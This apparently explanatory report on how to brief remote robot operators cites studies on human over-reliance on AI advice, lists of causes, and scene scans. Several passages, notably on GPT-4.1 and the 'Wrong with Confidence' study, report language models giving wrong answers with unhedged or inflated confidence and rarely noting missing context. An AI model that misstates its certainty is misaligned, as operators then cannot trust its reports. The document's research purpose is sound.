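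Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People agreed with 47 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no uncertainty score and 56 percent when they saw one. For right answers, the figures were 82 and 77 percent. The score did not help, and the apparent harm could be due to chance. Another group saw a separate score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent for people who saw no score, and may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking.

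The wording of a doubt may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt on 404 people. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, first-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase worked less well. UC Irvine (2025) reports that uncertain phrasing can help people judge how accurate a language model is.

Stating what is unknown can help only if the model expresses doubt in the right places. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Unhedged answers were wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for hedged ones, so an operator could not safely assume that an unhedged answer was right.

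Replacing the hedge with a number creates a similar problem. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 assigned its chosen pieces an average probability of 97 percent but was right 53 percent of the time. When they asked the model separately how sure it was, its answers averaged a realistic 55 percent, but they were only weakly related to whether a particular choice was right. Adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19 to 50 percent but barely changed the stated uncertainty. An operator who reads "60% likely" could therefore learn little about the current stop, even if that figure is accurate across a thousand stops.

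A number that expresses medium uncertainty can also have the wrong effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment in which medium uncertainty increased trust.

### Lists of other causes

A list of possible causes can help a lot if the right one is on it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. One group had no help, a second had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and a third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for half the patients.

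| Help | Correct | Average time per patient | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis reliably improved accuracy, and it did so in both easy and difficult cases. In the other two conditions, the difference from unaided students could be due to chance. Students ordered about the same number of tests in every condition, so the list probably helped by reminding them of an illness rather than by making them gather more evidence.

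The experimenters warned students that the list of diagnoses might be incomplete, but students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were still more confident than those with no help. A general warning that "other causes are possible" may help an operator just as little.

The break-even formula used earlier for named causes also works for lists:

(49 − 43) ÷ (75 − 43) = 19 percent

By this estimate, a list helps if it includes the right answer more than about 19 percent of the time. That threshold is far below the 97 percent calculated for Meyer's students, who needed little help. It is a rough figure, since the fall from 49 to 43 percent may not be real. A robot maker could probably exceed it by listing the most common causes from repair records. The extra time is harder to avoid. Students with a list took 53 to 81 seconds longer per patient.

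Seeing a list of alternative diagnoses does not always change doctors' minds. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) analysed responses from 194 family doctors who gave a first diagnosis and then, in one of two cases, saw a list of about 20 alternatives. After receiving more information about the patient, the doctors changed their diagnosis 50 percent of the time with the list and 47 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In three earlier trials, early suggestions had improved accuracy. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that a list could backfire because doctors who see their own first guess on it may become more confident.

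### Telling people to consider the opposite

A briefing could tell the operator to look for reasons why the named cause might be wrong, instead of supplying alternatives. Psychologists call this "consider the opposite". Kourtidis and colleagues cite a review that ranks it among the most effective ways to reduce bias in judgements about health.

The effects of considering the opposite can be small, however. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others. They also gave lower ratings on only some measures. The reported differences are significant only under a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test.

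The technique may also work better for estimating numbers than for identifying causes. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two explanations for why it works. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Both explanations depend on there being a middle answer, and there is none between causes such as a caught box and an overheated motor.

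General advice on how to think has also shown little benefit. In *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator*, 25 medical students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 76 percent when nobody had suggested a different diagnosis, and 60 percent when somebody had. An instruction about how to reason made no reliable difference, but a trial this small could easily have missed one.

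A briefing can be more specific by naming the observation that would rule out its guess. Operators would then have the kind of knowledge that protected the physicians in Mamede's study, who had learned which findings distinguish similar diseases.

### The warehouse briefing, line by line

The original briefing read: "Right arm stopped during lift. Box caught on shelf lip. Step back and lift again." A better version for the same stop might be:

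1. "Right arm stopped during lift. Wrist sensor recorded a jolt. Shoulder motor at 84°C, limit 90°C."
2. "Guess: box caught on shelf lip. Could also be an overheated motor."
3. "No sensor covers the floor behind the robot. Ceiling camera shows it."
4. "Guess is wrong if camera shows a gap between box and lip."

The first line contains only observations, including the jolt that led to the guess. An operator who later sees the jolt on the sensor display can recognise it as the same evidence and avoid counting it twice. In the motor version of the case, the operator could see that the temperature was above the limit, which conflicts with the guess. The wording should be equally plain for both causes. *How clinical features are presented matters* found that, among international medical graduates, weaker candidates favoured the diagnosis whose symptoms appeared in medical terms.

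The second line marks the cause as a guess and gives the main alternative, but this won't cancel the guess's influence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became much less willing to withhold an answer when an AI's answer was available, even a wrong one. Moving the guess further down probably wouldn't help either, since the Japanese interns made as many errors when they heard the diagnosis last.

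The third line names a place to check without suggesting what might be there, much as the nuclear operator did when he asked his colleague about the steam generators. The fourth lets the operator test the guess quickly, but it also sends them back to the shelf, so it cannot replace the line about the floor.

The new briefing leaves out "Step back and lift again", which depends on the guess.

### Three objections

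The new version has 52 words and the original has 15, so at four words a second it takes about 13 seconds to read instead of 4. The extra nine seconds matter little when a robot is standing still in a warehouse, but they matter more if a car is blocking traffic. In the earlier search model, an operator who loses nine of the ten seconds available has an 18 percent chance of spotting the person instead of 86 percent.

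An urgent briefing could be cut to 17 words: "Right arm stopped during lift. No sensor covers the floor behind the robot. Ceiling camera shows it." The operator could open the rest with a click. Leaving out the guess about the cause would slow down operators who cannot work it out themselves, so the short version suits cases where moving the robot safely is more urgent than repairing it.

Operators may also learn to ignore a caveat that appears every time. Bo and colleagues warn that their reminder might lose its effect with long use, and their participants answered only four questions. A robot with no rear sensor would give the same warning at every stop. If someone is behind it in one stop out of 50, as in the earlier made-up example, 49 of every 50 checks will find nobody. The robot could instead show the warning only when the operator orders it to move backwards. Operators might still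 click past it, but they would see it less often and when they need it.

Feedback could help operators learn which caveats deserve attention. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser that was always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate adviser 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the accurate adviser 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent. A company could tell operators after each repair what had stopped the robot.

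A robot can report which areas its sensors cover, even though it cannot report a person behind it whom it has not detected. This partly answers the last objection, that a system cannot list what it did not detect. The robot's maker knows each camera's position, direction and width of view. For example, the conventional 110-degree view that Fang and colleagues tested leaves 250 of the 360 degrees around the robot unseen. The robot can also report a failed sensor and calculate which part of the view the box is blocking.

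Software should generate this line from the robot's design and self-tests, because a language model may not mention what is unknown. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and they first noted the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of them.

An operator who knows the coverage can also judge how much reassurance to take from a briefing that mentions nobody. However, a sensor can cover an area without the software recognising what is there. A side camera on the Cruise robotaxi showed the trapped woman's feet and lower legs, so a coverage report would have listed that area as covered. A briefing should therefore never describe an area as clear just because a sensor covers it. Testing can show how often the system misses people within its view, and the briefing could include that rate, but the robot still can't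 detect whether it has missed someone this time.

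## Does it help to look at the scene before the briefing?

Looking at the scene first gives an operator a chance to notice dangers that the briefing leaves out, but it may do less to stop the operator from accepting a wrong cause. Several high-risk jobs already include this step, based mostly on experience rather than tests. The relevant experiments mainly studied doctors and other people using AI advice, although one studied operators of a real ground robot.

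An independent scene scan means looking over the whole scene without being guided by the cause named in the briefing. In the warehouse case, the operator could open the ceiling camera before reading "Box caught on shelf lip".

### Jobs that already include a look

In the United States, an air traffic controller taking over from another reviews the situation before the spoken briefing. Under *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration's rulebook for controllers, the incoming controller reads the current status displays, looks over the equipment and traffic, and listens to the voice channels, then tells the departing controller that the briefing may begin. After the transfer, the incoming controller checks the information again, and the departing controller stays to look for anything they both missed.

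The FAA presents this preview as a way to make handovers complete without adding much work, not as a cure for bias. The preview isn't fully independent, because it includes status information that other people have recorded, but it lets the incoming controller see the traffic before a colleague describes it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993) covers shift changes at the department's facilities, which include nuclear sites. Before taking over, the incoming operator should personally verify the important readings in a "walkdown" of the control panels. But the guide recommends that the departing operator come along and discuss what they see. The incoming operator can then ask questions right away, but may also hear why an alarm is lit before having time to consider the cause independently.

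The guide's advice on injuries covers a situation closer to that of a remote operator whose robot can't explain itself properly. If an injured person has to leave, the replacement should do a full panel walkdown, read the log and the latest checklist, and talk to the supervisor.

Many fire services teach the first officer at a burning building to look at every side of it, if possible by walking all the way round. A trapped person or a basement entrance may be visible only from the back. The officer has normally heard the dispatcher's account on the way, so this look comes after a briefing. It can still be independent of that account, because the officer takes the same route round the building whatever the dispatcher said.

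### What people do in practice

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson, Roth and colleagues looked for 21 handover strategies in observations from four settings: NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railroad dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 in at least one setting. In all four, the person taking over assessed the current situation before or during the spoken update. Nuclear operators called this "walking the board", while railroad dispatchers glanced at large wall displays.

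Because the newcomer could see the situation, the briefing could focus on what the displays got wrong or left out. A map showed where the ambulances were, so a departing dispatcher didn't normally list their positions, but mentioned any that the map had wrong and facts it couldn't show, such as a broken stretcher. A robot's briefing could likewise omit the shelf, which the camera shows, and report the motor's temperature when the arm stopped.

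Newcomers seldom used the conversation to test what they heard. In 16 handovers at mission control, 8 of 75 questions were attempts to detect an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Most of the others asked for detail, raised a new topic or confirmed understanding.

Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any strategy worked, and they relied on notes that observers had taken for other purposes. Conditions were also easier than in remote operation. An update took one to five minutes at the ambulance centre and 10 to 15 at the nuclear plants, and the person taking over could question the person leaving face to face.

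### Writing down the first impression

Forensic scientists have a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies a fingerprint from a crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print or irrelevant details of the case. The examiner can revise the record later, but has to show what changed.

An FBI mistake in 2004 illustrates the reason for this. The bureau wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reasoned backwards, letting the features of Mayfield's prints influence how they read the unclear print from Madrid. The case shows how a comparison can distort an earlier reading, but it is not a measure of how much the unmasking procedure helps.

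A remote operator could make a similar record before the briefing appears by marking people and obstacles on the ceiling camera picture and adding a short note such as "gap between box and lip". A written note is harder to misremember than the readings in Manzey's life-support experiment, although an operator could still explain it away.

### Doctors who diagnosed first and still followed the AI

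Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, an AI system that searches the medical literature and suggests diagnoses, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. People who made a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer ended up agreeing with it more than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if a first judgement protected people from a machine's influence.

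Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's output from the start.

| | Specialists who diagnosed first | Specialists who worked alongside the AI | Residents who worked alongside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the AI | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.29 to 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
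| First-choice diagnosis correct | 48 to 56% | 45 to 60% | 49 to 62% |

The correlation reflects how consistently the doctor and the AI were right or wrong on the same cases, and a value of 1 means they always were. Two different wrong diagnoses therefore count as agreement. In the group that diagnosed first, only the doctor or only the AI was right in 6 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 37 percent in the other group.

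This complicates the advice to look first. Someone who has formed an opinion may still drop it when a machine offers another, particularly after struggling with a hard case. In Huang and colleagues' interpretation, doctors who see the AI's answer from the start may treat it as one more piece of information.

But agreeing with this AI was often sensible. PULSE was right 57 percent of the time, while junior specialists working alone averaged 35 percent. The five doctors who diagnosed first corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initial errors after seeing PULSE's output, and each gained more than they lost by switching from right answers to wrong ones. So the high correlation doesn't show that diagnosing first made doctors easier to mislead.

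The comparison is also weak because it involved eleven doctors, with different people in each group, and Huang and colleagues do not describe assigning them at random. They write that doctors were especially susceptible to wrong suggestions when the AI's output came early with little help in interpreting it. That remark supports looking first, but they give no separate figures for it.

### Making people answer before they see advice

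A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such steps, in which people had to answer before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these steps reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so operators may dislike having to look at the scene before the briefing even if it works.

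In the skin-disease research by Xu and colleagues, people also did worse with a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement. These experiments are better evidence about wrong advice than the PULSE study's agreement scores, which mix good and bad advice. They make it likely that looking at the scene first gives some protection against a wrong cause suggested in the briefing, but the PULSE results suggest that this protection may be limited.

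The case for looking first is stronger in the bystander version. In the AI experiments, the person's first judgement and the machine's advice answered the same question, so one could replace the other. But if an operator sees someone kneeling behind the robot and is then told "Box caught on shelf lip", both facts are true, and accepting the briefing gives the operator no reason to forget the person.

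### Taking away the picture

An early scan won't help with a hazard that appears later, when the operator is absorbed in the task. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) studied this problem in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*. Their 23 participants, staff at French aerospace institutes, worked at a screen in a closed room and operated a real ground robot that was outdoors.

The robot drove to a search area and found a metal target with a short message on each side. The operator then took over with a joystick to read both messages on the video. During this task, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started to drive itself back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a warning, the control mode flashed, and the mission status became "Back to base". All the participants had practised this situation and been told to let the robot return immediately.

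Eight of the 12 operators with the normal screen kept trying to read the target. They were surprised by the robot's behaviour but said they had not noticed the low battery or any of the other changes. The remaining four noticed the failure and let the robot go.

For the other 11 operators, the software removed the video for one second when the battery event began. Then, for three seconds, it showed a message explaining what the robot was doing where the video had been. The video came back with the message over it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

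All 11 operators noticed the battery failure, and 10 let the robot return. The other believed there was enough power to continue. After the battery event, operators with the normal screen spent 91 percent of their time looking at the video, compared with 60 percent for those who had briefly lost it. The second group also looked at more parts of the screen, about eight on average instead of five.

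The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear which part of the interruption worked, because Dehais and colleagues combined removing the video, displaying a message and stopping the robot. During the blank second before the message appeared, 9 of the 11 operators looked elsewhere, 5 of them at the battery gauge. This suggests that removing the video helped free their attention, but no group saw the message without losing the video first.

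This is some of the most direct evidence available about robot operators, but it concerns a problem the robot had detected. In the bystander version of the warehouse case, the software would have no such message to show. It could still replace the shelf picture with the ceiling camera's view and leave the operator to find the person.

Dehais and colleagues regard the technique as a last resort for very hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed, because removing information can itself be dangerous. A remote driver should not lose the road view for one second, because a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in that time.

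### Three versions for a remote operator

A company could combine a scan and a briefing in different ways. These are three versions for the warehouse robot.

| Version | What the operator sees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, then briefing | Ceiling camera first, then the text | No named cause steers the search | The operator may not know what matters |
| Briefing, then prompted scan | The text, then "Check the whole scene" | The operator understands the problem | The shelf may keep the operator's attention |
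| Prompt naming areas | "Check the floor behind the robot and the aisle on its left" | The operator can quickly check known blind spots | The operator may neglect other areas |

An operator who looks at the scene before the briefing may spend time on irrelevant details, such as a pallet that has stood in the same place all day. The operator may also see the box near the shelf lip and reach the wrong diagnosis without being led to it by a briefing.

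The general prompt looks weakest. In Skitka's flight task, the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reliably help. "Check the whole scene" at least doesn't send the operator back to the shelf, but an operator who is already thinking about the shelf may only glance at the rest. A fixed route, like the fire officer's walk round the building, would make the scan depend less on what the operator has just read.

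In the nuclear simulation, a colleague noticed a fault after a question about the steam generators, which gives some support to prompts that name areas. But a list of areas may draw attention away from anything it leaves out, like the arrows in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. The list should therefore come from the gaps in the robot's sensor coverage, not from the named cause, which would probably put the shelf first.

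For a stopped robot, combining the first and third versions looks most promising. The operator would first see the ceiling camera's view, with software outlines around the areas that the robot's sensors don't cover, and could then open the briefing. The outlines would save time without suggesting a cause. None of the experiments described here compares these arrangements, so a company should test them against each other before choosing one.

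The first look also goes out of date. The fuller briefing proposed earlier takes about 13 seconds to read, and a person can walk up behind the robot in that time. The operator needs a second, shorter look at the robot's path just before moving it, whichever version the company chooses.

### What ten seconds costs

A scan uses time at every stop but finds an extra hazard at few of them. Suppose that it takes ten seconds and raises the chance of noticing a person behind the robot from 60 to 80 percent. These figures are invented. If someone is there in 1 of every 50 stops, the scan finds one extra person in every 250 stops:

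1 ÷ (1/50 × 0.20) = 250

At ten seconds each, those 250 scans take about 42 minutes. The cost rises as hazards become rarer.

| How often someone is behind the robot | Stops per extra person noticed | Scanning time per extra person noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 250 | 42 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | 2,500 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 25,000 | 69 hours |

If a three-second prompt naming areas worked equally well, the first figure would fall from 42 minutes to about 13. But a quicker prompt might be worse overall if it led to fewer people being found.

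When a robot is standing still in a warehouse, the main downside of scanning is lost work, so even a few hours of it may be worthwhile to notice someone the robot could injure. This assumes that standing still is safe. If the robot is holding a heavy box above someone's head, ten seconds is a long time to wait, and the operator may need to secure the load first.

A car stopped in a traffic lane is also at risk from other vehicles. If the first row of the table applied to the car, and one in ten unnoticed people were hurt when it moved, the scan would prevent one injury in every 2,500 stops. It would be worth doing only if ten more seconds in the lane caused equally serious injuries less often than that. The answer could differ between a quiet street and a motorway, so a company should not use the same scan time for both.

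A moving vehicle leaves no time for this procedure. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers nearly 140 metres in ten seconds. The incoming operator has to watch the road, and the vehicle should stop safely before the handover where it can. It then has to stay stopped long enough for someone to look, which the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did not do. Any briefing that must be given while the vehicle is moving should be short enough to hear without looking away from the road.

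### When the scan becomes a box to tick

An operator who finds nobody in hundreds of scans may start to treat the ceiling camera check as a formality before the repair. Software can confirm that the operator opened the picture, but not that they took it in. Some of Manzey's participants failed to take in their readings.

Established procedures also need supervision. The U.S. Department of Energy tells supervisors to watch handovers from time to time and review the completed checklists. Watching is probably more useful, because a completed checklist looks the same whether or not the person looked at the panels. The FAA warns controllers not to rush or let others rush them, and since July 2026 has explicitly required them to refer to a checklist during the relief briefing. A remote-operation company that measures its staff by how quickly they clear requests would encourage them to rush.

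It can be harder to answer a question about the scene without looking than to tick a box marked "Scene checked". For example, the software might ask the operator to mark every person visible on the ceiling camera. This works well when people are usually in view, but if the picture is nearly always empty, the operator can learn to press "None" without looking.

Airport security software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag and records whether the screener finds it. A robotics company could do the same during training by adding a person to some of the ceiling camera pictures from recorded stops. This would show who was looking and give operators the experience of finding someone the briefing had not mentioned. The company should keep the artificial people out of live pictures, where an operator might mistake a real bystander for a test.
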